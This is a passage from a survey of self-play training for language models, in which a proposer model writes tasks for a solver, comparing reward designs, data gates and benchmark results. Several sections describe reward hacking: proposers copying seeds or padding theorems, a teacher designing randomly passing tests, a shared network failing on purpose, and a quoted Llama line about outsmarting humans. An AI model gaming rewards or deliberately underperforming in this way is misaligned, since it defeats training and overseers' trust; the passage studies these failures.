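Zhao and colleagues started the loop with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. After that, the proposer's prompt for deduction and abduction tasks includes a few of its earlier tasks and an instruction to write something different. The "zero" in the name refers to the lack of outside tasks, though the model had already been trained on a great deal of human text and code.

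### R-Zero: marking by majority vote

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) designed *R-Zero* for questions that a computer can't mark by running a program. They make two copies of a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training, and train them separately. The proposer, which they call the challenger, writes competition-style maths questions, and the solver tries to answer them. The challenger trains for 5 steps while the solver stays fixed, then the solver trains for 15 steps on questions from the updated challenger, and the cycle repeats.

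The solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. The challenger's prompt asks it for an answer too, but R-Zero doesn't use it. With p̂ as the share of attempts that gave the most common answer, the challenger's reward is:

max(0, 1 − 2|p̂ − 1/2| − repetition penalty)

The penalty is the share of the batch with similar wording, so if a quarter of the questions are near copies of each other, each of those copies loses 0.25. To build the solver's training set, R-Zero generates 8,000 questions and keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers agree.

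The vote share can differ from the solve rate because the solver's most common answer may be wrong. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 12, and the solver answers 15 five times, 12 four times and 7 once. The vote share is one half, so the challenger gets the maximum reward before any penalty. The label is 15, so the solver's training rewards the wrong answer and discourages the right one. If the solver had answered 15 all ten times, the challenger would have earned nothing and the filter would have dropped the question, although the solver had plenty to learn from it.

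An ambiguous question can also earn the full reward, because the solver may split its answers between two reasonable readings. Huang and colleagues expect the filter to remove many ambiguous questions, but it removes only those for which no answer gets three votes.

### What each reward favours

The table compares the two proposer rewards with learnability and exact regret, leaving out R-Zero's repetition penalty. The comparison applies when the solver's most common answer is correct, so that R-Zero's vote share equals the solve rate s.

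| Solve rate s | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | Learnability, s(1 − s) | Exact regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/8 | 0.875 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.875 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 7/8 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(In the first row, the most common answer can't be correct, so the entry for R-Zero is only what its formula gives at zero. In practice the reward on a question the solver never gets right could be anything from 0 to 1.)

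The regret column follows from the definition of regret. If a correct answer exists and earns a reward of 1, the best possible return is 1. The solver's average return is s, so its regret is 1 − s. Absolute Zero gives the proposer a reward equal to this regret, except when the solver fails every attempt, in which case the reward is 0.

In a maze, the cut-off would exclude levels with no solution, but here the executor has already shown that a solution exists, so the cut-off instead excludes tasks the solver is unlikely to learn from. For example, an abduction task might use a program that multiplies two whole numbers, rejects 1 as an input, and returns the product of two enormous primes. The regret is 1, but the solver is unlikely to find the solution however much it practises. Without the cut-off, a proposer could earn the maximum reward by repeatedly writing tasks like this.

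Zhao and colleagues describe their reward as highest for moderately difficult tasks. The formula actually pays most for tasks that the solver gets right only once. What rescues their description is the small number of attempts, because a very hard task usually produces no success at all and so earns nothing. If the solver has a chance p of succeeding on each of n attempts, the proposer's expected reward is:

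(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ

This peaks when p is about 26% with eight attempts and about 17% with sixteen, so using more attempts to measure the solve rate would push the proposer towards harder tasks.

R-Zero's formula and learnability both fall as the rate moves away from one half in either direction, so they put tasks in the same order. Huang and colleagues use learnability to justify their formula. They cite a result that the solver's distance from an optimal policy is at least p(1 − p)/2β², where β is a training setting that controls how much the policy may vary. This lower bound is largest when p is one half. But p is the chance of earning the reward, and R-Zero gives that reward for matching the vote, so the argument supports questions that split the solver's answers, whether or not the label is right.

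Both rewards encourage the proposer to learn where the solver is weak. The proposer writes each task before the solver attempts it, so it can learn this only from past rewards. As in PAIRED's mazes, the solver has no similar incentive to learn about the proposer.

### How much the models improved

Zhao and colleagues tested their models on three coding benchmarks and six maths benchmarks, none of which used Absolute Zero's task types. The table compares the average scores of their 7-billion-parameter models with those of models that started from the same weights but trained on problems from existing collections.

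| Starting model and training | Outside problems | Coding | Maths | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no further training | – | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| With Absolute Zero | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| With Open-Reasoner-Zero (maths) | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, no further training | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| With Absolute Zero | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| With AceCoder-Rule (coding) | 22,000 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |

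Absolute Zero drew attention with the claim that it beat the best earlier model by 1.8 points (50.4 to 48.6) without any outside problems, but the two models had different starting points. When both methods started from the plain Qwen model, training on 57,000 maths problems worked better than Absolute Zero. Absolute Zero's gain in maths is still striking, because the model had practised only on code, and other models trained on code improved in maths by an average of just 0.65 points.

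Larger models gained more. The overall score rose by 5.7 points for the 3-billion-parameter Coder model, 10.2 for the 7-billion model and 13.2 for the 14-billion model. On tests that resembled the training tasks, the two larger models were still improving after 200 training steps, while the smallest had levelled off. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from rewarding the proposer, since the plain 7-billion model still scored 45.4 when only the solver was trained.

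R-Zero reports changes over time in more detail. The table shows average scores on seven maths benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen3 base model. The last row gives the share of majority-vote labels for the largest model that Google's Gemini judged correct.

| Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
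| 1.7 billion | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4 billion | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |
| Correct labels (4 billion) | – | 71% | 56% | 49% | 42% |

Most of the improvement came in the first round, and every model eventually got worse with further rounds. Huang and colleagues call this a collapse, though the models still scored well above where they started. By the fourth round, most of the labels were wrong.

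Huang and colleagues doubt that incorrect labels alone explain the decline, because the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving when only 49% of its labels were correct, while the smallest model had already peaked when 71% of its labels were. They suggest that a model training only on its own output may also lose variety and exaggerate its own biases.

They also checked whether the questions got harder, using 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and treating the answers of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as correct. The solver from the first round got 59% of the first set right, 53% of the second and 47% of the third. This is a good test because it holds the solver fixed. The untrained model's scores didn't fall steadily, at 48%, 52.5% and 44%. Some of the added difficulty may also come from badly written questions, since any solver will score lower on questions with no clear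 answer. On the third set, the solver from the third round beat the one from the first by only 3.5 points, or seven questions.

In a direct comparison on the maths benchmarks, R-Zero scored 49.9 and Absolute Zero 46.4 with the 4-billion-parameter model, and 53.7 and 52.7 with an 8-billion-parameter one. These scores are weak evidence about which proposer reward is better, because R-Zero had trained on maths and Absolute Zero on code. Huang and colleagues also give R-Zero's 8-billion score as 54.7 elsewhere, and this one-point discrepancy is as large as R-Zero's lead at that size.

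R-Zero may be most useful as preparation for training on human-labelled maths problems. Running it first raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score by 2.35 points compared with training on those problems alone.

### The "uh-oh moment"

Zhao and colleagues also trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and found its written reasoning occasionally alarming. In the example they quote, the model wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They call this the "uh-oh moment" and conclude that systems like theirs still need human oversight.

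One transcript shows that the trained model can produce such a sentence. Showing that Absolute Zero made such sentences more likely would require counting them over many samples from the Llama model before and after training. A Llama model trained by reinforcement learning on human-written problems would be a good second comparison, since any reinforcement learning might have this effect.

The sentence's significance also depends on whether the model was proposing or solving tasks. A proposer earns reward for tasks that the solver usually fails, so "outsmart" would fairly describe its job. The sentence would be stranger from a solver predicting a program's output. It wouldn't establish a lasting aim in either role, because a model can write a dramatic line and then behave no differently. A change in behaviour would be better evidence, such as a proposer exploiting flaws in the executor after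 writing about outsmarting people. The incident is a good reason to read more transcripts, but it is weak evidence about what self-set tasks do to a model's goals.

### eva: regret without a right answer

Researchers had already treated prompts as levels in alignment training, where a model learns to give responses that people prefer. In *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*, Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) described eva, a method in which a creator supplies prompts and a solver responds to them. They framed this as a minimax regret game, with the creator as the teacher.

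A request for a poem has no correct answer, so a reward model (a network that predicts human preferences) scores each response. The best possible response is unknown too. Eva therefore samples several responses from the solver and estimates regret from their scores:

estimated regret = best score − average score

If three responses score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, the estimate is 0.3. When every score is 0 or 1, this formula gives 1 − s if any attempt succeeds and 0 if none does, which is Absolute Zero's reward. A second version of eva, for training on responses generated in advance, subtracts the worst score instead of the average. On right-or-wrong tasks, that version would give every partly solved task the same estimate.

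Eva scores the existing prompts, samples them in proportion to their estimated regret, and has a language model rewrite the chosen ones to be more demanding or to cover new ground. As Ye and colleagues note, this is close to ACCEL, except that eva rewrites prompts instead of moving walls. They didn't train eva's creator to maximise regret because they thought this could make training unstable.

Eva improved Google's Gemma-2-9B-it on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts drawn from real users. The model's win rate rose from 51.6% to 60.1% with one standard training algorithm and from 52.6% to 62.4% with another. The version of eva that updates prompts during training did about as well as ordinary training with six times as many human prompts.

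eva's weak point is its reward model, which Ye and colleagues treat as always right. If the model scores similar responses erratically, the prompt appears to have high regret, and eva will generate more prompts like it. Absolute Zero's executor avoids this problem, but only for tasks that a program can check.

### What followed

Later systems mostly kept the loop and changed what the solver works with. *Dr. Zero* (2026) has the proposer write questions that take one or more search engine queries to answer. *V-Zero* (2026) applies the loop to images, labels questions by majority vote, and keeps those with a vote share between 30% and 80%. *Agent0* adds tools, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge as a third role.

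Other work changes the proposer's reward, since two tasks with the same solve rate can teach very different things. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a bonus for questions on which several variants of the solver disagree. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) objects that R-Zero's score measures how confused the solver is, not whether a problem would teach it to use a tool. *CompassPlay* (2026) rewards tasks that would change the solver's weights in the same direction as a set of reference problems. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue that the stability of the loop depends mainly on the check that decides which tasks enter training, and that the attention to rewards is misplaced.

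## Controlled tests of task proposers: what the teacher does with its reward

Several 2026 experiments with language models that write tasks examine whether checks matter more than rewards by changing one and holding the other fixed. Some also leave the proposer unrewarded, which shows how much of the solver's improvement depends on training the proposer.

### Training with and without a data gate

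Pu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model as both proposer and solver on one of Absolute Zero's task types, predicting the output of a Python program. Their data gate, like Absolute Zero's check, admits a task to training only if the program runs and gives the same output twice. With the gate off, any task in a readable format enters training.

They also varied where each reward gets its answers. The solver's reward for an answer depends either on whether it matches the program's true output or on how many of the solver's 16 answers agree with it. The proposer's reward is the solver's failure rate, measured against either the true output or the output that the proposer claimed. (A proposer that relies on its own claims can earn the full reward by claiming a wrong output, since a solver that answers correctly will then seem to fail.)

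To rule out quirks of Python, they repeated the runs in an invented language with 15 operators, where every valid expression gives exactly one whole number. Before training, the model scored about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the invented language.

| Gate | Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Python | Invented language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | True output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
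| On | True output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Own claim | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Own claim | True output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Own claim | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, the gate determined whether a run learned. All three gated runs learned, even the one in which neither reward used the true output, and all four ungated runs ended below 0.01.

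The ungated solvers that earned reward for agreement learned to agree on wrong answers. Suppose the true output is 8, but 12 of the 16 answers are 7 and the other four are 8. Each wrong answer earns 0.75 and each right one 0.25, so training makes 7 more common. Once all 16 answers are 7, the reward is at its maximum, and changing the answer can't increase it. Within about 200 steps, these solvers were earning almost the full reward with almost no correct answers.

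The ungated solvers rewarded for the true output failed for a different reason. The proposer filled the training pool with programs whose output depended on random ordering, how the computer displays decimals, or side effects, so there was often no reliable answer to learn. This better explains why the solvers stopped improving than why they lost the ability they started with.

Programs in the invented language can't be ambiguous. There, solvers with a truthful reward stayed near their starting level without a gate, while those rewarded for agreement got worse. The claim that no reward is enough without a gate therefore holds for Python, but not for an environment that rules out ambiguous tasks by design.

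### A truthful proposer and a small leak

Both ungated Python runs that rewarded agreement collapsed, and the one whose proposer was measured against true outputs collapsed sooner. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They think that such a proposer concentrates on clean, well-structured programs, on which a solver's answers converge fastest. The proposer's access to the truth doesn't help the solver, because the solver's reward still depends only on agreement.

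This explanation is uncertain. Elsewhere Pu and colleagues argue that agreement is easiest on ambiguous tasks, which suggests the opposite. The difference in speed also seems to be based on one run of each kind, and in the invented language the run with the truthful proposer reached the higher final score (0.38 against 0.18).

They then tried leaky gates, using the version in which neither reward depends on the truth. A 5% leak admits one in twenty of the tasks that a strict gate would reject. From the start of training, this leak barely changed accuracy on the Python test (0.668 against 0.674), but the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Python test accuracy was still 0.651 with a 20% leak but fell to 0.004 with a 40% leak. A broader average over several tests did not reveal this collapse, staying slightly above its starting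 level even at 40%.

Opening the gate later didn't help either. After 150 steps with a strict gate and 300 more with a 5% leak, accuracy was 0.420, compared with 0.674 for a run that kept the gate strict. Surprisingly, the late leak did more damage than one present from the beginning, though the difference may partly reflect variation between runs.

A strict gate didn't keep the curriculum going indefinitely. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered the pool, mostly because few were at a suitable difficulty. The solver learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly from old tasks, and stopped improving after about 440.

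### Valid theorems that waste practice

A gate that confirms a task has an answer may still let through tasks that aren't worth solving. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, working in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model 3,323 theorems to prove. For each theorem the solver had not yet proved, the proposer wrote a simpler, related one, which the solver attempted eight times.

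The proposer's basic reward was the same as Absolute Zero's (1 − s, where s is the solve rate, or zero if every attempt failed), with one change. Theorems with solve rates in the top 30% of the batch also got a reward of zero. With this reward alone, the proposer drifted towards long theorems with conclusions of the form "A or B or C". Eventually more than 80% of its theorems had such conclusions, compared with under 10% of the targets, and its average conclusion was nearly ten times as long as a target's.

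Proving one part of an "or" statement proves the whole statement, so the extra parts presumably made the search harder without requiring new mathematics. Lean could not detect the problem because the theorems and proofs were both valid.

Bailey and colleagues' method, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), adds a third copy of the model, the guide, to rate each new theorem. It rates relevance to the target from 0 to 5, complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and redundant premises as 0 or 1. The guide score is:

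relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

The score can't go below 0, and it is 0 whenever complexity is 3 or 4. The proposer's reward is the guide score multiplied by 1 − s. For example, a theorem with relevance 4, complexity 1 and no redundant premises scores 6. If the solver proves it in two of eight attempts, the reward is 6 × 0.75 = 4.5. A rambling theorem that the solver proves once in eight attempts would get 0.875 under the basic reward, but it gets 0 if the guide rates its complexity as 3.

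With the guide, the new theorems stayed about as long as the targets, and the solver proved more targets at every point in training, even though it had fewer practice theorems that it could solve. Using fitted curves, Bailey and colleagues estimated that the solver would eventually prove 67.1% of the targets with the guide and 65.5% without it, a small difference given that the fits vary by about 1.1 points.

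Even the unguided version did much better than ordinary training on the targets alone. The degenerate theorems wasted practice but did not make the solver collapse, which is consistent with what Pu and colleagues found about strict gates. The curriculum was much worse when the proposer had neither the guide nor a target theorem to work from. It still wrote plenty of difficult theorems, but the solver did no better than with ordinary training.

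The guide depends on human judgement as well as the model's. Bailey and colleagues developed its instructions during a long test run by reading the proposer's theorems and penalising the flaws they saw. The guide doesn't learn during self-play, so a proposer that found a new kind of flaw might not lose any reward for it.

A problem with the solver can also stop a proposer from learning. With a different training algorithm, the solver's attempts at a theorem became nearly identical, so they tended to all succeed or all fail. The proposer received no reward in either case, so it had almost no signal to learn from.

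### A reward for direction, and a shortcut

*CompassPlay*, which rewards tasks for having a similar training effect to a set of reference problems, measures that similarity with gradients. For a proposed task with a verified solution, the program calculates a gradient, g, which describes how training on that solution would change the solver's weights. It calculates another, g_ref, for the reference problems. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

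cos(g, g_ref) = (g · g_ref) / (‖g‖ ‖g_ref‖)

The reward is 1 if both gradients would move the weights in the same direction, 0 if the directions are perpendicular, and negative if they oppose each other. Dividing by the gradients' lengths prevents the proposer from getting a higher reward just by writing tasks with large gradients.

In the Lean version, the reference was the proof of a theorem that the solver had already proved, and the proposer saw that theorem as its seed, or starting point. The easiest way to match the seed's gradient was to write the seed again. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible proposals were close copies. An earlier audit found that 77.5% differed from their seed only in names and spacing. The proposer rewarded for difficulty also saw the seed, but under 1% of its proposals were copies by iteration 40, so the new reward caused the copying.

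Multiplying the reward by 1 − J, where J measures the overlap in wording between the proposal and the seed, kept copying below 0.5% from iteration 60 to iteration 150. Rewarding novelty alone also stopped the copying. But compared with a solver trained with the difficulty reward, the solver trained with novelty alone proved 7.9 fewer theorems on average, while the one trained with the combined reward proved 13.6 more.

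These differences are small and come from single runs that each proved around 2,000 theorems. The combined reward's main advantage was speed, since it matched the difficulty reward's final total with 40% less computing time. By iteration 150, the totals were 2,031 and 2,010.

### Paying for measured improvement

The most direct way to judge a task is to train on it and see whether the solver improves. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, built a method called SOAR that does this with two copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model:

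1. The proposer writes several sets of 64 maths problems, with answers.
2. Copies of the solver train on each set for 10 steps.
3. The copies attempt 64 hard problems from an existing collection.
4. The proposer earns the gain in accuracy, averaged over several copies. Every problem in a set gets the same reward.
5. The solver goes back to its earlier weights, unless recent rewards average more than one percentage point. In that case, an improved copy becomes the new solver.

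The original model failed each of the hard problems in all 128 attempts, so ordinary reinforcement learning gets almost no reward to learn from. The proposer never sees these problems. In early trials with example questions in its prompt, it often copied the examples, much as CompassPlay's proposer did.

Sundaram and colleagues then trained new solvers on the best of these problems together with the hard ones, and tested them on hard problems held back from training. On the MATH collection, solvers trained only on hard problems solved 9.6% of the test problems at least once in 32 attempts. Adding SOAR's problems raised this by 9.3 percentage points, while using four times as much computing without them raised it by only 2.8. On another collection, HARP, SOAR's problems added 4.2 points. The solvers were still far from reliable, since their success rate on a single attempt at a MATH problem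 roughly quadrupled but only from 0.5% to about 2%.

SOAR does not filter out problems with incorrect answers. When Sundaram and colleagues had a Claude model judge the useful problems, it rated 63% as well posed and only 32.8% as having fully correct answers. This seems to conflict with Pu and colleagues' result, but SOAR in effect filters updates to the solver instead of tasks. It discards most of the solver's training and keeps an update only if the solver improves on real problems. The runs were also short, and the promoted solvers had trained on at most 256 of the proposer's problems.

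To isolate the effect of the reward more clearly, Sundaram and colleagues trained three proposers with the same procedure but rewarded them for problems of moderate difficulty. These proposers gave correct answers more often (55%), but their problems covered a much narrower range. The effective number of distinct ideas in 128 problems was 10.8, compared with 34.9 for an untrained proposer and at least 32 for proposers trained with SOAR's reward. One of the three wrote problems that helped new solvers little or not at all on the hard problems.

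SOAR's drawback is the amount of compute it needs. *CompassPlay* reimplemented SOAR because no public code was available, and this version needed 16 short training runs for every update to the proposer. Twenty updates took 109 GPU-hours, compared with 95 for a full 200-step run of *CompassPlay*. The SOAR solver also ended up worse than the untrained model, but this result is less informative than the compute figures because it comes from a single short run with several changes to the method.

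### How much a trained proposer adds

The coding experiments in *CompassPlay* include a control that trains only the solver. All versions started from the same 7-billion-parameter model and trained only on programming tasks. The scores are averages over three coding tests and five maths tests.

| What trains | Runs | Coding | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 46.6 | 40.5 |
| Solver only | 1 | 55.0 | 48.0 |
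| Solver and proposer, Absolute Zero's difficulty reward | 3 | 56.9 | 47.7 |
| Solver and proposer, gradient reward | 3 | 58.4 | 50.4 |

Training only the solver produced about four-fifths of the coding improvement seen with the difficulty reward, and all of the maths improvement. This is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' own solver-only test of Absolute Zero.

The control was only a single run, and its proposer wasn't frozen. Both roles shared the same weights, so the proposals changed as the solver learned, even though the proposer received no reward. The result shows that rewarding the proposer added little, but not that a fixed proposer would have done as well.

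The gradient reward's advantage is also less certain than it looks in the table. It beat the difficulty reward by 2.65 points in maths, but its maths scores had a standard deviation of 2.87 points across the three runs. It also used 32 human-written maths problems with solutions as its reference, which the difficulty reward did not have. Each step took longer with the gradient reward, so with equal computing time (69 GPU-hours) it led by only about 1.0 point in coding and 0.7 in maths.

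Training the proposer seems to matter more in longer runs. When Bailey and colleagues froze theirs, the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem the proposer could write, which left it with less useful practice. Training with the frozen proposer still beat ordinary training on the targets, but training with a trained proposer did better, even without the guide. In SOAR, the best results using problems from an untrained proposer were about as good as those using problems from a trained one, so training the proposer mainly made good results more reliable.

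Some of a teacher's value comes from the order of the tasks. *Question Begets Question* (2026) kept the same 6,000 maths problems and changed only the order of the training rounds. The curriculum order added 2.02 points. The method raised a model's score on recent AIME competition problems from 5.6% to 16.5%.

### What each remedy prevents

Ambiguous programs entered training because no check kept them out. Agreement on wrong answers required both the lack of a check and a reward that ignored whether answers were correct. The convoluted theorems and copied seeds came from the reward, since Lean accepted them as valid. The reward also caused topics to narrow in Sundaram and colleagues' comparison, since the proposers that kept their variety had no better check on their answers.

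| Remedy | What it prevents | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Data gate | Tasks with no definite answer, and the collapses that follow | Valid tasks that teach nothing, or a shortage of new tasks |
| Novelty term | Copies of a task that the proposer can see | New tasks with no bearing on the goal |
| Guide | Irrelevant or needlessly complicated tasks | Flaws that its instructions don't cover |
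| Measured progress | Sets of tasks that don't improve results on the reference problems | Useless tasks within a helpful set, or harm to skills that the reference problems don't test |

When a program can check the tasks, a data gate needs the fewest resources of these remedies, and it is still needed alongside the others. Both CompassPlay and SGS relied on strict verification before scoring a task's usefulness. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) build the check into the reward in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*. Their proposer writes optimisation problems, such as choosing the cheapest production plan, and gets no reward unless separate software can solve the problem. If it can, the reward also depends on whether the proposer's own code gets the right answer and on how the problem's variables and constraints fit together. The researchers report that this works better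 than a pass-or-fail reward or one based on solve rate.

Rewarding the proposer for the solver's measured progress is, in principle, the broadest remedy, because the proposer earns no reward for a trick that doesn't help the solver. But measuring progress requires outside problems, and Absolute Zero was designed to run without any. CompassPlay's gradient reward takes less compute, but its coding version also needs outside problems. People therefore still choose what the solver should get better at, even when a model writes all the practice tasks.

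## Bug-writing teachers: what a model learns by making another fail

Software repair suits self-play because a program's tests can confirm both that a bug breaks something and that a repair fixes it. The teacher model introduces bugs into working code and gets a higher reward when another model, or the same model in another role, has trouble fixing them.

### Breaking and repairing real programs

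In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a single 32-billion-parameter model from Meta both to write bugs and to fix them, with a different prompt for each job. When writing bugs, the model starts with a real code repository in a sandbox and must work out for itself how to run the tests. It then writes one patch that creates a bug and a second that weakens the tests so they no longer catch it. The solver gets the damaged code and the reverse of the second patch, which shows what the repaired program must do.

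Each bug then has to pass a data gate with seven checks:

1. The test files exist in the original repository and include every file that the second patch touches.
2. The model's program for reading test results works.
3. Enough tests pass on the original code.
4. The bug changes a minimum number of files.
5. Enough of the passing tests fail once the bug is in place.
6. Weakening the tests makes some of those failures disappear.
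7. Restoring any one of the changed files, with the others still broken, makes at least one failing test pass.

The last check stops the model from padding a bug with irrelevant edits.

An invalid bug earns the teacher −1. A valid bug that the solver always or never repairs earns −0.8. For any solve rate s in between:

teacher's reward = 1 − 1.8s

When the solver attempts a bug eight times, the teacher earns 0.775 if one attempt succeeds, 0.1 if four do, and −0.575 if seven do. The solver earns 1 for a repair that passes all the tests and −1 otherwise. Some of its failed repairs become new starting points, because a partly repaired program looks more like a real programmer's mistake than a program with a chunk of code missing.

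The model gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-bench Pro, two collections of real software issues. It also stayed ahead of a model trained on human-written issues and tests from the same repositories, even though the benchmarks describe problems in ordinary English and its self-play tasks did not. Wei and colleagues put the standard error of a comparison on SWE-bench Verified at about 2 points, so small gaps between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

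In a much smaller test, *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) re-implemented the method with a different model and 101 starting issues. The model's score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 27.7% to 29.1%, a much smaller gain than in the original test.

Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, checked whether the bugs get harder. They also used one model for both roles, on single Python functions. A frozen copy of the solver repaired fewer of the teacher's bugs as the teacher trained, so the bugs did get harder. The solver kept up, repairing more bugs from a frozen copy of the teacher as its own training went on, but its early gains on bugs written by people later shrank. The teacher had drifted towards strange bugs, and a test that detects a broken program can't detect whether a person would plausibly have broken it that way.

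To address this, they rewarded the teacher for bugs that resemble a set of 900 reference bugs and mixed those bugs into the solver's practice. Together, these changes raised the average repair rate across four sources of bugs from 29.1% to 36.1%. Either change alone added less than two percentage points.

### How much the solver's failures teach the teacher

Wei and colleagues also tried rewarding the teacher with 1 for any valid bug and −1 for any invalid one, regardless of how the solver performed. The solver trained almost as well. They suspect that a solve rate from eight attempts is too noisy, and a single number too uninformative, for the teacher to learn what makes a bug hard. This result weakens the case that the teacher learns a detailed model of its student, at least over 150 training steps.

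A more capable teacher might not need such a model either. Wei and colleagues point out that it could write a test that passes at random one time in five, then scramble the code so that the solver can't find the trick. Since their reward peaks at a true solve rate of about 0.2, the teacher would get close to the maximum reward from any solver, and the solver would learn nothing. If the rules forbid randomness, the teacher can imitate it with a calculation based on the text of the solver's answer. A less drastic strategy is to find one adjustable kind of difficulty, such as the length of a multiplication, and keep increasing it. They conclude that self-play of this kind shouldn't run as deep as it does in Go. The teacher should stay close to its original instructions and to real code.

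### A probe that stands in for the solver

Measuring solve rates is also slow, since one attempt at a software task can take tens of minutes. Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, avoid most of this with a method called PROPEL. It uses a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activations. For bug-writing it works like this:

1. An untrained teacher writes bugs, and the solver attempts each one up to three times.
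2. A frozen copy of the teacher reads the record of how each bug came about. The probe learns to predict from its activations whether the solver will repair the bug on some attempts but not all.
3. The teacher then trains by reinforcement learning. A valid bug earns the probe's score and an invalid one earns −0.2, with no solver runs at all.
4. At the end, real solver runs show whether the new bugs have the intended difficulty.

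The table shows the result on 11 repositories that neither the probe nor the teacher had trained on. It covers only bugs with at least two usable solver attempts.

| Solver's result | Before training (61 bugs) | After training (148 bugs) |
|---|---|---|
| Always repaired | 72.1% | 19.6% |
| Sometimes repaired (the target) | 9.8% | 19.6% |
| Never repaired | 18.0% | 60.8% |

The share of bugs at the target difficulty doubled, but the count rose from 6 to 29 in a single run, and the difference is only about two standard errors. The larger change was that most bugs became too hard, so the teacher had clearly learned to write harder bugs.

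The evidence is stronger for small programming puzzles like Absolute Zero's induction tasks, where Wolf and colleagues ran three seeds. With the probe, the share of tasks that a 3-billion-parameter solver got right one to three times out of eight rose from 10.1% to 20.0%. A teacher trained with live solver runs reached 14.0% and used 53,664 attempts, compared with 22,592 for the probe.

The teacher also learned to favor topics that the probe scored highly. In the puzzles for the 3-billion-parameter solver, the most common topic, sorting, grew from 32% of tasks to 74%. Using the lower of two probes' scores reduced this slightly, to 69%, with 17.3% of tasks at the target. A better remedy was to train a second probe to reject valid tasks that the first had scored highly but that missed the target. This second probe was trained either with or without added examples of the overused topic. The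 version without them brought the top topic back to 32% and kept 15.3% of tasks at the target, though in only one run.

### Does the teacher model its student?

Unlike the students in the maze experiments, a bug-writing teacher has a clear incentive to model another agent, because its reward depends on where that agent will fail. This incentive may therefore have moved from the student to the teacher.

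The teacher learns over many rounds which kinds of bug tend to go unrepaired, much as a student fits the distribution of its tasks. It doesn't watch the solver at work and adjust the bug, so it is not yet reading a player in the background section's sense. A language model could do more, for instance by reasoning about which line a solver would check first. People have already written some reasoning of this sort into the prompt for PROPEL's bug-writer. The prompt recommends changing where data goes, such as the dictionary key that stores a result, because the resulting error message won't point to the altered line.

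PROPEL shows that a network's activations contain some information about how hard a task will be, and that a teacher can learn from it. The information was weak for bugs, where the probe's balanced accuracy was 59%, compared with 50% for guessing. The bug-writer and the solver were the same model, so it's also unclear whether the probe detects what is hard for that model in particular or features that make a bug hard for almost any solver.

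Wolf and colleagues lean towards an explanation based on a general property of the task, because the same probe also helped train teachers from other model families. With a Mistral teacher, the share of puzzles at the target rose from 5.2% to 9.6%. But this test changed the teacher and not the solver, so it can't show whether the tasks suited that solver in particular.

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that simple probes could predict both how hard people find a question and how often the model itself would get it right, and that the two predictions differed. Human difficulty was easier to predict, and predictions of the model's own success got worse as the model reasoned longer. A probe may therefore pick up general difficulty more readily than a particular solver's weaknesses.

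The student's particular weaknesses matter for choosing tasks. In *SWE-growth*, a second, frozen repair model attempts the same bugs as the student, somewhat like PAIRED's antagonist. The bug-writer earns reward when the student always fails and the frozen model succeeds at least half the time, or when the student sometimes succeeds and the frozen model does better. Liang and colleagues also tested this comparison with another frozen model in place of the student, and the bugs that separated the two frozen models were often unsuitable for the student. In the first round, 42% of the tasks selected for reinforcement learning failed the original rule for the current student, and the selection missed 71% of the tasks that met it.

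A direct test of whether teachers model their solvers would be to take two solvers with similar overall scores but different weaknesses, and train one teacher against each. If each teacher's bugs were harder for its own solver than for the other, the teachers would have learned something about their particular solvers.

### One network, two rewards

A network that both writes and repairs the bugs might gain by failing on purpose. Suppose training added the teacher's reward to the solver's average reward, where the solver gets 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. The table compares the teacher rewards from Absolute Zero and R-Zero.

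| Solve rate s | Total with 1 − s | Total with a peak at one half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3/4 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

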